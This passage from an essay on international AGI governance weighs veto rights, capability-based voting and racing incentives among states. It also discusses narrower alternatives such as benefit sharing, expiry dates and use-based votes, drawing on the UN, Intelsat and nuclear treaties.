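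The two justifications for the veto lead to different rules. If the veto is a concession to get a state to take part, it should be no larger than the state requires, and it should end when the others no longer need that state. France and China probably received more than they required in 1945. Someone who thinks great powers deserve a larger say has no reason to object to that, or to Article 108, which lets them keep the veto.

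Forethought defends the American majority in its plan only as a concession to secure American participation. It calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks such a group may be the only feasible way for other countries to get any real say over AGI. A critic could accept this reasoning and still ask whether the United States would join with less than 52 per cent of the votes.

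The record of the League and the UN is evidence about what brings states into an institution, but not about whether the United States deserves a majority. The UN has lasted eighty years and the League failed, but that doesn't show which had the fairer rules.

Arguments about who deserves votes do not clearly favour the leading states. If contributing to AI earns votes, AI companies and the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment also have a claim. Almost every country has a claim if votes go to those exposed to the risks, because nobody could opt out of a catastrophe. Chesterman reports that a UN advisory body examined the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven wealthy countries belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred states belonged to none.

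Fairness can still matter, because states that consider a rule unjust may join reluctantly, comply less or support a rival body, as the IMF's loss of legitimacy in developing countries suggests. Hatz notes a related criticism that proposals relying on a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries with the technology and countries without it.

### Whether capability should buy a seat

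If greater AI capability brings more votes, states have a reason to build the capability that joint control is supposed to limit. Forethought, for example, suggests that American allies could strengthen their position by starting an AGI programme of their own, or by buying as many chips as possible and promising to use them only in an international project. It also mentions a harsher version, in which they threaten to race faster and take fewer precautions.

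In the early 1960s, according to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival to the American satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get. They would presumably have got better terms if they had had better rockets.

The usual reply is that states race even without the promise of a seat. In September 2026, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* described the United States and China as racing to develop more powerful models while voicing their own concerns about the risks, though nobody had offered either of them a seat for winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In its model, states may race even when they expect to end up worse off, because coming second would be worse still. If being first is worth −1 and being second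 is worth −3, each tries to be first, though both would prefer that nobody raced. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged.

Racing looks less inevitable in other models. In the final example in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two states that both hold back get 5 each, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. A state that trusts its rival to hold back therefore does better by holding back too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and looks for the cost levels at which pausing serves their own interests. If governments are close to such a level, rewarding capability could do real harm by tipping them towards racing.

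These models compare racing with pausing, so they do not show how much difference a seat would make. The difference is probably small for the United States and China, because the wealth and military power at stake are worth far more than a privileged vote. The objection is stronger for countries such as Britain, France, India or Japan. These countries are unlikely to finish first, so a place on the governing council might be one of the main things a national programme could gain them.

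Nuclear history is somewhat reassuring on this point. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs although the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them no recognised status for doing so, which suggests that other motives were enough. The qualifying date for that status had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could earn it by testing a bomb later. An AI treaty could likewise award seats according to capability on a past date. This would prevent a race for seats, but it would also fix the ranking of states, which has caused trouble for the UN.

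### Less costly ways to accommodate power

A general veto is simple to write and protects its holder against almost any decision it opposes. Several narrower arrangements would give a leading state less protection but leave the organisation more able to act. Nobody has tried them on AI, so the effects below are inferences from the bargaining models and the historical cases.

| Arrangement | Effect on a leading state's willingness to join | Main weakness |
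|---|---|---|
| Narrow veto | Almost as strong as a general veto, if it covers what the state fears most | Disputes about which decisions it covers |
| Abstention in one's own case | Lower, especially for a state that expects a hostile majority | States may ignore the rule |
| Benefit sharing | Higher, if the others can supply something the state lacks | A state with a decisive lead could stop sharing |
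| Expiry and review dates | Higher, because the commitment is limited | The agreement may lapse, or the review may come too late |
| Recalculated votes | Higher for a rising state, lower for one that expects to decline | Votes based on capability reward racing |

**Narrow vetoes** fit the negotiating record of 1945 best, since the American and Soviet governments insisted on a veto over the use of force and gave way on other matters. Forethought applies a similar limit to the allies, who would have a say only in major decisions, partly to avoid gridlock. In a halt, a veto might cover only changes that tightened a state's own obligations. The UN's founders let permanent members use the veto to decide what it covered. To keep its veto narrow, an AI treaty would need to list the covered decisions in advance or let someone other than the veto holders decide.

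Requiring members to abstain in their own cases would reassure weaker members but worry a state with few friends, as it worried the Soviet Union in 1944. China would be in that position in an American-led body. In a council of only China and the United States, if China abstained on a complaint against it, the United States would decide the complaint alone. The two governments might accept that for inspections, since each could inspect the other, but they would be unlikely to accept it for sanctions.

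**Benefit sharing** attracts mainly the states that are behind, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion that it could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. Forethought says the gains from AGI could be so large that even a small fraction would be enormously valuable, which would make it easier to find terms that everyone accepts. But it leaves open whether anyone could enforce such commitments once one member had a decisive advantage. Without enforcement, a leader could join, collect the others' contributions and keep the results.

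**Expiry and review dates** make it less risky for a leading state to join, because it does not have to predict its interests for decades. The other members also know when they can ask for better terms. New START, the American–Russian treaty on nuclear arms, shows both the use and the limits of such dates. Finke describes how it ran for ten years and was extended by the two governments for five more shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

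America's partners in Intelsat accepted American control at first in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. Forethought thinks a similar exchange is possible for AI, but warns that the United States may be less willing to make it if it expects its dominance to grow. Its partners should also be more careful than they were in Intelsat, because the most important decisions about an AI's aims may come before the first review, and a state that has gained a decisive lead by then would have little reason to renegotiate.

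**Recalculating votes** would keep the rules in step with a changing ranking, but a formula based on computing power would give both the leading country and its rival a reason to build more data centres. Suppose votes follow each country's share of computing power, with 60 per cent for the leader, 25 for its rival and 15 for everyone else, and important decisions need two-thirds. If the rival doubles its computing power and nobody else adds any, its share rises to 40 per cent, enough to block those decisions, while the leader falls to 48 per cent and loses its majority.

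Intelsat avoided this by basing votes on use, so a state gained votes by relying on the shared satellites and not by building a rival system. The formula was still open to argument, because long-distance domestic calls counted towards a country's share. Forethought notes that this raised the American figure because of traffic to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. A joint AI project could also base votes on use, but members of a halt would have no common product to use. A halt would have to base votes on something else that racing does not increase, such as population or payments to the inspectorate.
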